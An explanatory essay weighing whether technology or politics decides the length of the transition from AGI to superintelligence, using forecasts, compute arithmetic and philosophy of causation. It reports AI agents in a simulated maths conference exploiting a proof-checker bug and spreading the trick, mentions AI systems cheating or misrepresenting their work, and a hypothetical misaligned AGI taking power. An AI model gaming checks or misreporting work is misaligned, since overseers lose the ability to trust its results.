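# Whether technology or politics decides the transition from AGI to superintelligence

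## What lies between human-level AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a human can do. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability across nearly all of that work. The transition is the period between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, and estimates of its length run from months to many years. Most forecasters treat the transition as a technical matter, asking how fast computing power will grow, how fast algorithms will improve, and how much of AI research the AI systems themselves will take over. Others give at least as much weight to states, regulators, and the rivalry between the United States and China.

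### Where the transition begins and ends

The length of the transition depends partly on how forecasters define AGI and superintelligence, and they disagree on both. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a low bar for AGI and a very high one for superintelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, whereas superintelligence has to outperform organisations. As a rough yardstick, a superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it needs a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because better tools would make them more capable, and without a cut-off date they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

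The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compares AI with individuals. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional. The group also sets a much higher bar for AGI than DeepMind does, requiring an AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

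Genewein and colleagues would place such a system somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. The transition as AI Futures defines it therefore starts some time after the transition as DeepMind defines it. It probably ends earlier too, since an AI could outclass every living chemist and still fall short of what the whole profession achieves in a decade. The same events might count as a one-year transition under the AI Futures definition and a transition of several years under DeepMind's.

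The difference at the upper end could be small. Software copies easily, and a company with one expert-level AI can run as many instances of it as its chips allow. Genewein and colleagues count millions of instances working in parallel as a single superintelligence. If the copies cooperate well, AI might pass the bar set by groups of people soon after the bar set by individuals, but nobody yet knows which kinds of problems the copies would cooperate well on.

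Some published odds use yet another starting point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within one year of that milestone, and a 60% chance that it follows within three. Those odds don't apply to the DeepMind interval, which starts and ends at different points.

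Both groups assume that AI can become much more capable than humans. Genewein and colleagues argue that this is possible because AI is a program, so people can copy it with everything it has learned, run it faster on more hardware, and pool the experience of its copies. These advantages grow with computing power, which doesn't improve human brains. A superintelligence in this sense would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because chemical reactions take time, factories need time and energy to build, and some mathematical problems have no efficient exact solution.

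### Effective compute

The standard measure of technical progress towards superintelligence is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any additional chips.

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, computation per dollar of hardware rises by a factor of about 1.5, investment in computing by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

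Because the factors multiply, losing one slows growth but does not end it. At the full rate, a thousandfold increase takes just under three years. If spending stayed flat, the other two factors would still produce growth of 4.5 times a year, and the same increase would take about four and a half years. With improvements in algorithms alone, it would take a little over six years.

This arithmetic treats the factors as independent, but they are partly linked. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic innovations greatly improve large training runs but barely help small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Where that holds, flat spending would also reduce the algorithmic gains,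 and four and a half years would be too short an estimate. Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, guesses that the effect is small given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

Measurement is also a problem, because any claim that a new algorithm reaches "the same performance" with less computation depends on how performance is measured. The AI Futures forecasters now show the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as the default on their website. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Evidence from Anthropic has since given a reason to agree. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that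 advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan's main subject is a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw language model compresses text. Pretraining loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but it does not account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

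### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level to superhuman AI, which can operate in parallel and speed one another up. Growth in effective compute alone does not explain the transition.

The simplest pathway is scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computation. It is the only pathway with a track record to extrapolate from, and it might suffice even if no single system became cleverer, because millions of human-level systems running at high speed would already be something new. A second possibility is a new paradigm, an architecture or training method very different from today's large networks pretrained on human text. Such a shift could greatly reduce the data or energy needed, but almost nobody can predict one.

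Superintelligence might also emerge from collectives of AGI agents that divide up work as firms and markets do, and together achieve what no member could alone. The last pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This process could accelerate explosively, peter out, or do anything in between. Weak forms already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

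### Seven bottlenecks

Against these pathways Genewein and colleagues set seven things that might slow or stop progress, each with forces that might overcome it.

| Bottleneck | How it would slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality training data runs short as models grow | Synthetic data, simulations, learning from interaction; methods that need less data |
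| Economic and resource demand | Investment, chips, energy and sites for data centres cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
| Limits of the neural paradigm | Large pretrained networks prove unable to reach AGI | Extensions of the paradigm or a new one, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Each further advance costs more effort and larger experiments | AI researchers that are cheap to multiply and choose experiments better |
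| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data | Large collectives of AI systems; learning through contact with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level quickly and reliably, so improvement loses its signal | Tests that AI helps to build; human feedback with AI assistance |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse, military or political abuse, or public backlash lead to regulation or caps | Economic and political pressure, races between states, weak global oversight |

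The authors regard the weight of each bottleneck as an open research question, though they lean one way on some. They suspect that "research gets harder" may slow progress only slightly. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors have estimated that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years. If AI systems could do the work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many of them, at the same cost, in a little over a year, though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

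The authors worry more about the evaluation problem. They describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not stop the rest. Self-improvement that relied on such a checker would reward exploiting bugs instead of proving conjectures, and faster computers would not fix this.

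Six of the seven bottlenecks are technical or economic, and AI companies are already working on them through research, engineering and fundraising. The seventh, deliberate slowdown, is different because better engineering does not lift a legal limit. In the paper, the main force against a slowdown is competition between states and between companies, which is itself largely political. Politics can also affect the other bottlenecks. For example, a government that restricts chip exports tightens the economic bottleneck.

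Genewein and colleagues give reasons to think that politics could matter either little or a great deal. They call harmonised international regulation an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target", since a country that slows down alone risks its economic and military position. If countries fail to coordinate for this reason, the six technical and economic bottlenecks largely determine how long the transition takes, and politics adds only a small delay. But Genewein and colleagues also think that large, visible accidents, or credible near misses, could make further steps towards superintelligence politically or legally infeasible, so that a political decision holds up the transition even where it remains technically possible and affordable.

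Forecasters can easily overlook the disagreement between the technical and political views of the transition, because many of their forecasts exclude deliberate slowdown from the start. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters have stated that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecast does not include an estimate of how likely that assumption is to hold.

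As of December 2026, AGI by either definition still lies ahead in these forecasts, but AI already speeds up AI research. The evaluation group METR, which had inside access to Anthropic, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Few actors can change this pace. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the leading systems. In July, 1,386 employees of such companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately slow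 automated AI development. The Chinese government also matters, because Chinese models trail by only about four months on the Epoch index. The AI Futures forecasters suspect that the true gap is wider, and in August they saw no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects. Chip suppliers carry out much of what the US government decides. Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November after the United States tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's daily news digest, *The Wire* (2026). The next day's digest carried a Bloomberg report that Chinese data centres were nevertheless running Nvidia chips not approved for export to China.

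## What it means to say that technology or politics "mainly" decides

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether technology or politics mainly decides the transition. One may be thinking of the day a superintelligent system first runs in a company's data centre, and the other of the years in which such systems change medicine, war and work. They may also mean different things by "mainly".

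### Capability and effects

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from useful to far beyond human ability. Davidson distinguished two kinds in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Capability takeoff concerns how quickly AI systems, taken together, approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff concerns how quickly AI's effect on the world grows from significant to comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

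Capability and impact need different measures. For capability, Davidson mostly counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The measure doesn't depend on whether they actually make it a priority. For impact, Davidson uses the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%, which depends on permits, factories and habits as well as on AI. In the report's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold while physical capital and the level of technology stayed the same.

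AI's impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy, and if those barriers fell gradually over several decades, a fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. Impact could also grow faster than capabilities if more advanced systems spread faster than their predecessors. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, suddenly takes power by force.

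Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably more important than capability takeoff, and also harder to forecast. The report's numbers are most reliable for capability. One limitation listed in Open Philanthropy's summary is that the model leaves out the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also distinguishes takeoff from diffusion, and reports that some forecasters worry about fast progress inside laboratories combined with slow effects outside them. Outsiders would then see little of what AI could do until a company decided to deploy it. That would be a problem for any theory in which politics sets the pace, because governments mostly respond to effects they can see. Davidson similarly notes that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warning shots, or early evidence of danger.

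The transition is a change in what AI can do, and the laws that influence it differ from those that influence AI's effects on society. A medical regulator that refuses to license AI diagnosis delays an effect but doesn't stop a company from training a better model, whereas a limit on chips might. Capability and effects are linked mainly through money. If hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, AI companies earn less and will find it harder to keep raising their investment in computing.

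### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that institutions set the pace concerns AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn the method into products, people and organisations decide whether to adopt them, and use spreads through the economy as firms, professions and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model does little to speed up the later stages.

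*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives two examples of slow diffusion. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the consequences of not modernising it have become plain. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The second example is weaker evidence, because use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. A company can quickly remove some barriers to diffusion by changing a product's design, but barriers that require a legislature or a profession to reorganise itself are harder to remove.

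This part of the argument is compatible with rapid growth in capabilities, and even with a superintelligence existing in a laboratory next year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' opinion of the thesis.

The original essay and the guide also make claims about capability, but these need separate support. The essay calls superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. The guide adds that recursive self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because AI cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful systems by improving its own technical design.

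This argument is much more convincing for deploying AI than for building it. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors. A company that wants AI to do its research needs hardly anyone's consent, and it already controls the workflow that has to change. Davidson likewise assumes in his model that software and hardware research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Building AI is also limited by external factors such as chips, electricity and the time experiments take, but better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

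By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were giving capability more weight. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, that will study both AI progress and the bottlenecks to its effects. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will.

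Their remaining doubt about self-improvement concerns open-ended tasks. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they tested whether frontier agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI's achievements on verifiable tasks, however, have become very large. Genewein and colleagues' examples from 2026 include a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an external force is added, and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks.

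*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how such a split could persist. In its model, AI that is good only at narrow tasks may be enough to make algorithmic progress accelerate by itself, while broad capabilities and economic growth lag behind. A company in that position would have an extremely fast research programme but not superintelligence, which has to cover nearly all cognitive work. The paper also allows that narrow progress may eventually spill over into tasks that are harder to verify.

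Kapoor and colleagues chart the positions in this debate by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. They use "technological determinism" for the view of people who take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, because they believe superintelligence would remove them. Many heads of AI companies express this view. Kapoor and colleagues were surprised to find it also among some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing the growth of capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

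Those critics are determinists only about effects, though. A campaign to slow AI down makes sense only if political decisions can change how fast capabilities grow. The critics believe politics could decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence, but technology would decide most of what happened afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues believe nearly the reverse. They expect highly capable models to keep arriving and to be widely available, and they look to institutions to shape how the models affect society.

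### Four meanings of "mainly", and an example

Even when the question is only about capability, "mainly" has at least four meanings. Someone who says that politics mainly decides how long the transition takes might mean that politics is a larger part of the cause than technology. They might mean that differences in policy account for most of the variation in the transition's length across the futures that seem possible. They might mean that politics is the binding constraint, the one factor whose relaxation would speed up the transition. Or they might mean that policy is the factor people can change.

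An example shows how far apart these can be, though its numbers are not a forecast. Suppose that getting from AGI to superintelligence takes a thousandfold rise in effective compute, or three orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow that much by the end of the decade, but they don't claim this would be enough for superintelligence. At their background rates, better hardware and rising investment together add about 0.57 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms add about 0.48, so the transition takes 2.9 years. If governments freeze the world's stock of computing power on the day AGI arrives, only the algorithms keep improving, and the transition takes 6.3 years.

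If AI takes over AI research and makes algorithmic progress ten times faster, efficiency triples about every five weeks instead of every year. Algorithms alone then add 4.8 orders of magnitude a year, so growth in the compute stock hardly matters. The transition takes 0.56 years without the freeze and 0.63 years with it.

Davidson's best guess, in the summary on Open Philanthropy's site, is that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten. That multiplier is a strong assumption, and ten times the effort need not produce ten times the progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. In this model, as AI becomes more efficient at those tasks, the tasks it cannot do increasingly limit overall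 progress.

A third policy is a ban that stops all progress towards superintelligence for ten years, after which development resumes where it left off.

| Policy | Algorithms improve at the background rate | Algorithms improve ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.9 years | 0.56 years |
| Compute stock frozen | 6.3 years | 0.63 years |
| Ten-year ban | 12.9 years | 10.6 years |

The same freeze adds 3.4 years to the transition if people do the research, and about 25 days if AI does.

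### Shares of the cause

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 paper) that when causes interact, nobody can assign each of them a quantity of the result. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, an observer can tell who built more of it by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to decide who built more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and it makes no sense to say that a man owes so many inches of his height to his genes and so many to his surroundings.

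Some causes do allow such a division. *Apportioning causal responsibility*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010, first published in 1988), opens with a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. In classical physics, it makes sense to ask which of the two contributes more to the acceleration. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add up. Removing the charge would not change the gravitational force.

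The growth of effective compute resembles this particle, at least on paper. With no restriction and algorithms improving at their background rate, hardware and investment supply about 55% of the annual growth in orders of magnitude, and algorithms supply about 45%. But politics has no share of its own to compare with theirs, because a freeze works by setting the contribution of hardware and investment to zero.

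The number of years is harder still to divide up. In the table, the fastest transition (automated research, no restriction) takes 5.7 years less than the one with a freeze and no automation. The share of that gap due to the freeze depends on which change is made first. If automation is removed from the fastest case first, the freeze then adds 3.4 of the 5.7 years, or 60%. If the freeze comes first, it adds 25 days, or about 1%, and the loss of automation adds the rest. The average is 31%, but the freeze would not add that share in either order.

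Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees at all. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that it doesn't, and point out that rival measures of degree give conflicting results. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire. No fire could have started without oxygen, but a careless smoker might well have started one without the lightning. Oxygen therefore ranks higher if we measure how necessary each cause was, but lightning ranks higher if we measure how close each came to being sufficient, because forests always have oxygen and seldom burn.

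Political permission is necessary for the transition, much as oxygen is necessary for the fire, because a worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would prevent superintelligence. But permission is far from sufficient. No government forbids travel faster than light, and nobody has managed it. Someone who thinks politics matters most can judge importance by necessity, while someone who favours technology can judge it by sufficiency, and learning more about AI will never settle their argument.

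Baron and colleagues propose a way around this problem. In one example, several people dump equal amounts of toxic liquid into a lake, but most of what one of them dumped evaporates first. We can ask who caused more pollution, without needing to ask who was more of a cause of it. For the transition, the useful question is then how many years a particular policy would add in particular circumstances. The table gives the answer for the freeze, with one figure in each column.

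### Shares of the variation

Baron and colleagues limit their argument to particular events. They find it plausible that one kind of cause can be stronger than another across a population, for example that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease in Britain than obesity. Statisticians often make such comparisons by dividing up variance, the average squared distance of the cases from their mean. For the transition, we would ask how much of the variance across possible futures comes from differences in technology and how much from differences in policy.

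If we set the ban aside for now and treat the other four cases as equally likely, the mean length of the transition is 2.6 years.

- **Technology** explains about 73% of the variance. Averaged over both policies, the transition takes 4.6 years at the background rate and 0.6 years with automated research.
- **Policy** explains about 14%. Averaged over both rates of algorithmic progress, the transition takes 1.7 years without the freeze and 3.5 years with it.
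- **Their interaction** accounts for the remaining 13%, because the freeze adds far more time in one column than in the other.

Lewontin's objection is that an analysis of this kind is local. It describes the population sampled, and a different mix of cases would give a different answer even if every causal relation stayed the same. The findings here that seem to favour technology change in this way. If automated research has a one-in-ten chance instead of an even one, policy's share rises from 14% to 59%, and technology's falls to 35%. The freeze still has the same effect in each column, and policy explains more only because the column in which the freeze matters has become more likely.

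Removing one source of variation can increase the total variation, as Lewontin showed, and it would do so here. If governments committed themselves to the freeze, policy would no longer be uncertain, and the transition would take either 6.3 years or 0.63 years. The variance would rise from 5.4 to 8.0, so forecasters would be less certain about the date despite knowing the policy.

Geneticists can sample real populations. There will be only one first transition to superintelligence, so forecasters have to imagine possible futures and assign them probabilities. Their estimates of how much of the variation technology or politics explains therefore partly reflect their own beliefs, including beliefs about which policies are worth including.

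That last choice can reverse the result. If the ten-year ban replaces the freeze and all four cases are again equally likely, policy explains about 95% of the variance, compared with 14% before, under the same assumptions about AI. Someone who considers a ban politically impossible will leave it out and conclude that technology decides the transition, while someone who considers it realistic will include it and conclude that politics does.

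Even if the ban has only a one-in-twenty chance, policy explains 78% of the variance, and at one in a hundred it explains 43%. Variance gives rare, extreme outcomes great weight because it squares each outcome's distance from the mean. A forecaster who cares mainly about the typical case might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-hundred ban and conclude from the same probabilities that policy hardly matters.

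The ban also meets the one condition under which Lewontin thought the analysis of variance could reveal how causes really work. It adds ten years whether or not AI has automated research, so the two effects add up without interacting. The ten-year figure is therefore a fact about the ban that holds whatever the odds, whereas the 95% figure depends on the odds.

AI progress can also lead to policy. Lewontin described a case in which the metabolism of an amino acid affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the discrimination lowers income. Under the standard equation, the outcome would count as heritable "economic success", although the discrimination could end without any change in anyone's genes. Similarly, governments might impose a freeze only once AI had visibly begun to automate its own research. Every future with a freeze would then also include automation, so no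 division of the variance could separate the two.

### The binding constraint

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate bottlenecks with medicine. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic might reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If the sceptic is right, trials are the bottleneck, and faster discovery would hardly bring cures forward. Kapoor and colleagues accept this diagnosis as a starting point and would then ask whether simulation or better-designed regulators could make testing faster.

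A binding constraint may explain none of the variation between possible futures. If every plausible future includes the same ten years of clinical trials, the trials delay a cure in all of them but explain none of the differences between them. A factor can also vary a great deal between futures without delaying anything.

Institutions can therefore set the pace of AI's effects while technology sets the pace of its capabilities. For example, a hospital may be waiting for a regulator while an AI company is waiting for its experiments to finish. Some forecasts about superintelligence conflict with the normal-technology thesis much less than the forecasters suppose. The remaining conflict is mostly over whether superintelligence could itself remove the institutional obstacles it faces.

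Under the ten-year ban, law is the binding constraint on capability. Faster chips and better algorithms do not raise capability while the ban lasts, and the constraint becomes technical on the day it ends. Under the freeze, there is no binding constraint in the strict sense, because either lifting the freeze or automating research would speed up the transition.

The example treats algorithmic progress as independent of computing power. This simplification may well be wrong, because algorithmic research itself needs compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, human researchers, AI capabilities and compute for experiments combine to produce better algorithms. The AI systems that do the research also run on chips. A freeze on the compute stock would therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

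Suppose the freeze halved the speed of algorithmic progress. The transition under the freeze would then take 12.6 years at the background rate and about 1.3 years with automated research. In the automated case, the freeze would add more than eight months instead of 25 days, and policy's share of the variance would rise from 14% to 29%.

If experiments became the scarcest input, the effect could be even larger. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might have most of its researchers waiting for results. Automation would then make a limit on chips more powerful, rather than almost irrelevant as in the simple version of the example. Which is closer to the truth depends on how well automated research labour can substitute for experiments.

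### What someone can change

Lewontin's main concern was practical. Even when genetic differences account for all the variation in a trait within a population (a heritability of 1.0), a simple change in the environment may still transform the trait. Otherwise, he pointed out, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable. Phenylketonuria, for example, is a genetic disorder that damages the brain, but doctors prevent most of the damage with a special diet. Before anyone had thought of the diet, an analysis of variance would have shown that diet explained none of the variation.

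A policy could matter even if it accounts for none of the variation in forecasts. The AI Futures forecasters assume that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, so slowdown policies account for none of the variation in their dates. This follows from the assumption and isn't evidence that a slowdown would fail. To learn what a policy could achieve, a government has to compare a world with the policy to one without it, however unlikely forecasters think the policy is.

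The answer also depends on who is asking. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can consider a freeze, which is not an option for one that neither makes chips nor hosts data centres. A single AI company can slow its own research, but its rivals may carry on. Timing matters too, because in the simple version of the example, the same freeze gains more time if it takes effect before AI automates research than after.

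Narayanan and Kapoor openly rely on this meaning of "mainly", describing their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction". They argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, so individuals, organisations and policymakers have many points at which to intervene and need to worry less about how fast capabilities develop. This is sensible advice about the effects of AI that ordinary businesses use. It is less useful to someone worried about what a superintelligence might do before anybody has chosen to deploy it, which is the possibility Davidson's extreme case describes.

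Politics can also influence the factors labelled "technology". In the example, 73% of the variance comes from whether AI automates AI research, but companies decide whether to hand their research over to AI, and a government could in principle forbid it. Where research would otherwise be automated, an effective prohibition would lengthen the transition from 0.56 years to 2.9, adding 2.3 years. The freeze alone would add 25 days, and the two together would add 5.7 years.

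## The argument that self-improving AI sets the pace

If AI takes over AI research, it might advance from human level to superintelligence before any government could respond. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument with explicit premises: human-level AI will exist before long, it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and this AI will soon lead to superintelligence. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that it holds only if nothing prevents it.

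A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People might lose interest in building superintelligence, or decide that it would be bad and prevent it by "legal, financial, and military means".

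Chalmers kept the definition of a defeater narrow because, if every obstacle counted, the claim that superintelligence will come absent defeaters would be nearly trivial. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Progress would level off because the systems lacked the capacity to continue, and the argument itself would have failed. A ban would count as a defeater because the capacity would exist but the law would stop people from using it.

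The argument therefore allows that politics could affect the transition. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. He also doubted that deliberate prevention could succeed indefinitely. But he took "soon" to mean within decades, which would give legislators plenty of time.

Anyone who wants to conclude that technology decides the transition needs a further reason to think that politics won't intervene. The usual reason is speed, and it gives an argument with four premises:

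1. AI will automate AI research.
2. Progress will then feed on itself, because better AI does better research.
3. The transition will therefore take months or a few years.
4. Law and diplomacy are slower than that.

So politics cannot be the main determinant of the transition.

### How close AI is to doing the research

There is good evidence that AI is taking over AI research. Much of it appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, but the share of all research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision also rose, from 1%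 in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which AI had to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. But the models are still unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

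Forecasts of full automation mostly extrapolate AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also expect full automation by 2028, whereas in a simple model by METR, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

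Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon full automation would require. For the 2025 AI Futures Model, Lifland estimated that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of about 125 years. A reader objected online that an AI that could reliably do ten years' work would already be superhuman, and the AI Futures Project replied that a lower requirement was a reasonable view. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because going from ten years to 125 takes fewer than four doublings, or about two years at seven months per doubling and just under one year at three months.

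Even the first premise includes an assumption about politics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes research that AI could do from research that it does. Research is "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers can for the same cost. Companies might still employ people to do that research because they are slow to reorganise or regulation requires it. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that AI research will become automatable, and that companies will automate it if nobody stops them.

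### Returns to research effort

Automation alone would not make progress accelerate, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. A growing workforce of automated researchers might only keep the pace steady. Economists measure the balance between these two effects with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

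Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and algorithms have taken a million days of work so far. Another million days will double that total, and the next doubling will take two million.

- If r is 1.5, the first doubling of effort makes AI 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. They have twice as much work to do for the next doubling, but they finish it in 71% of the time. Progress accelerates.
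- If r is 1, the chips run twice as many researchers, who do twice the work in the same time. Progress continues at a steady exponential rate.
- If r is 0.5, the chips run only 1.4 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. Progress fades.

Chan and colleagues write the same idea as an equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the work, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r, defined as λ/β, is greater than 1.

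Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the standard approach, which is to infer r from history. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, r is probably above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the subfields the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38.

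Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Each further doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than now.

On the same assumptions, the thousandfold rise in effective compute from the previous section's example would take about 18 months with no new chips. That is more than twice the 0.63 years in the example, which assumed that research ran ten times faster from the first day. But the calculation by Chan and colleagues is cautious, because it starts at today's pace and includes no sudden jump when AI takes over the research. They estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level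 AI needed no more computing power than current systems.

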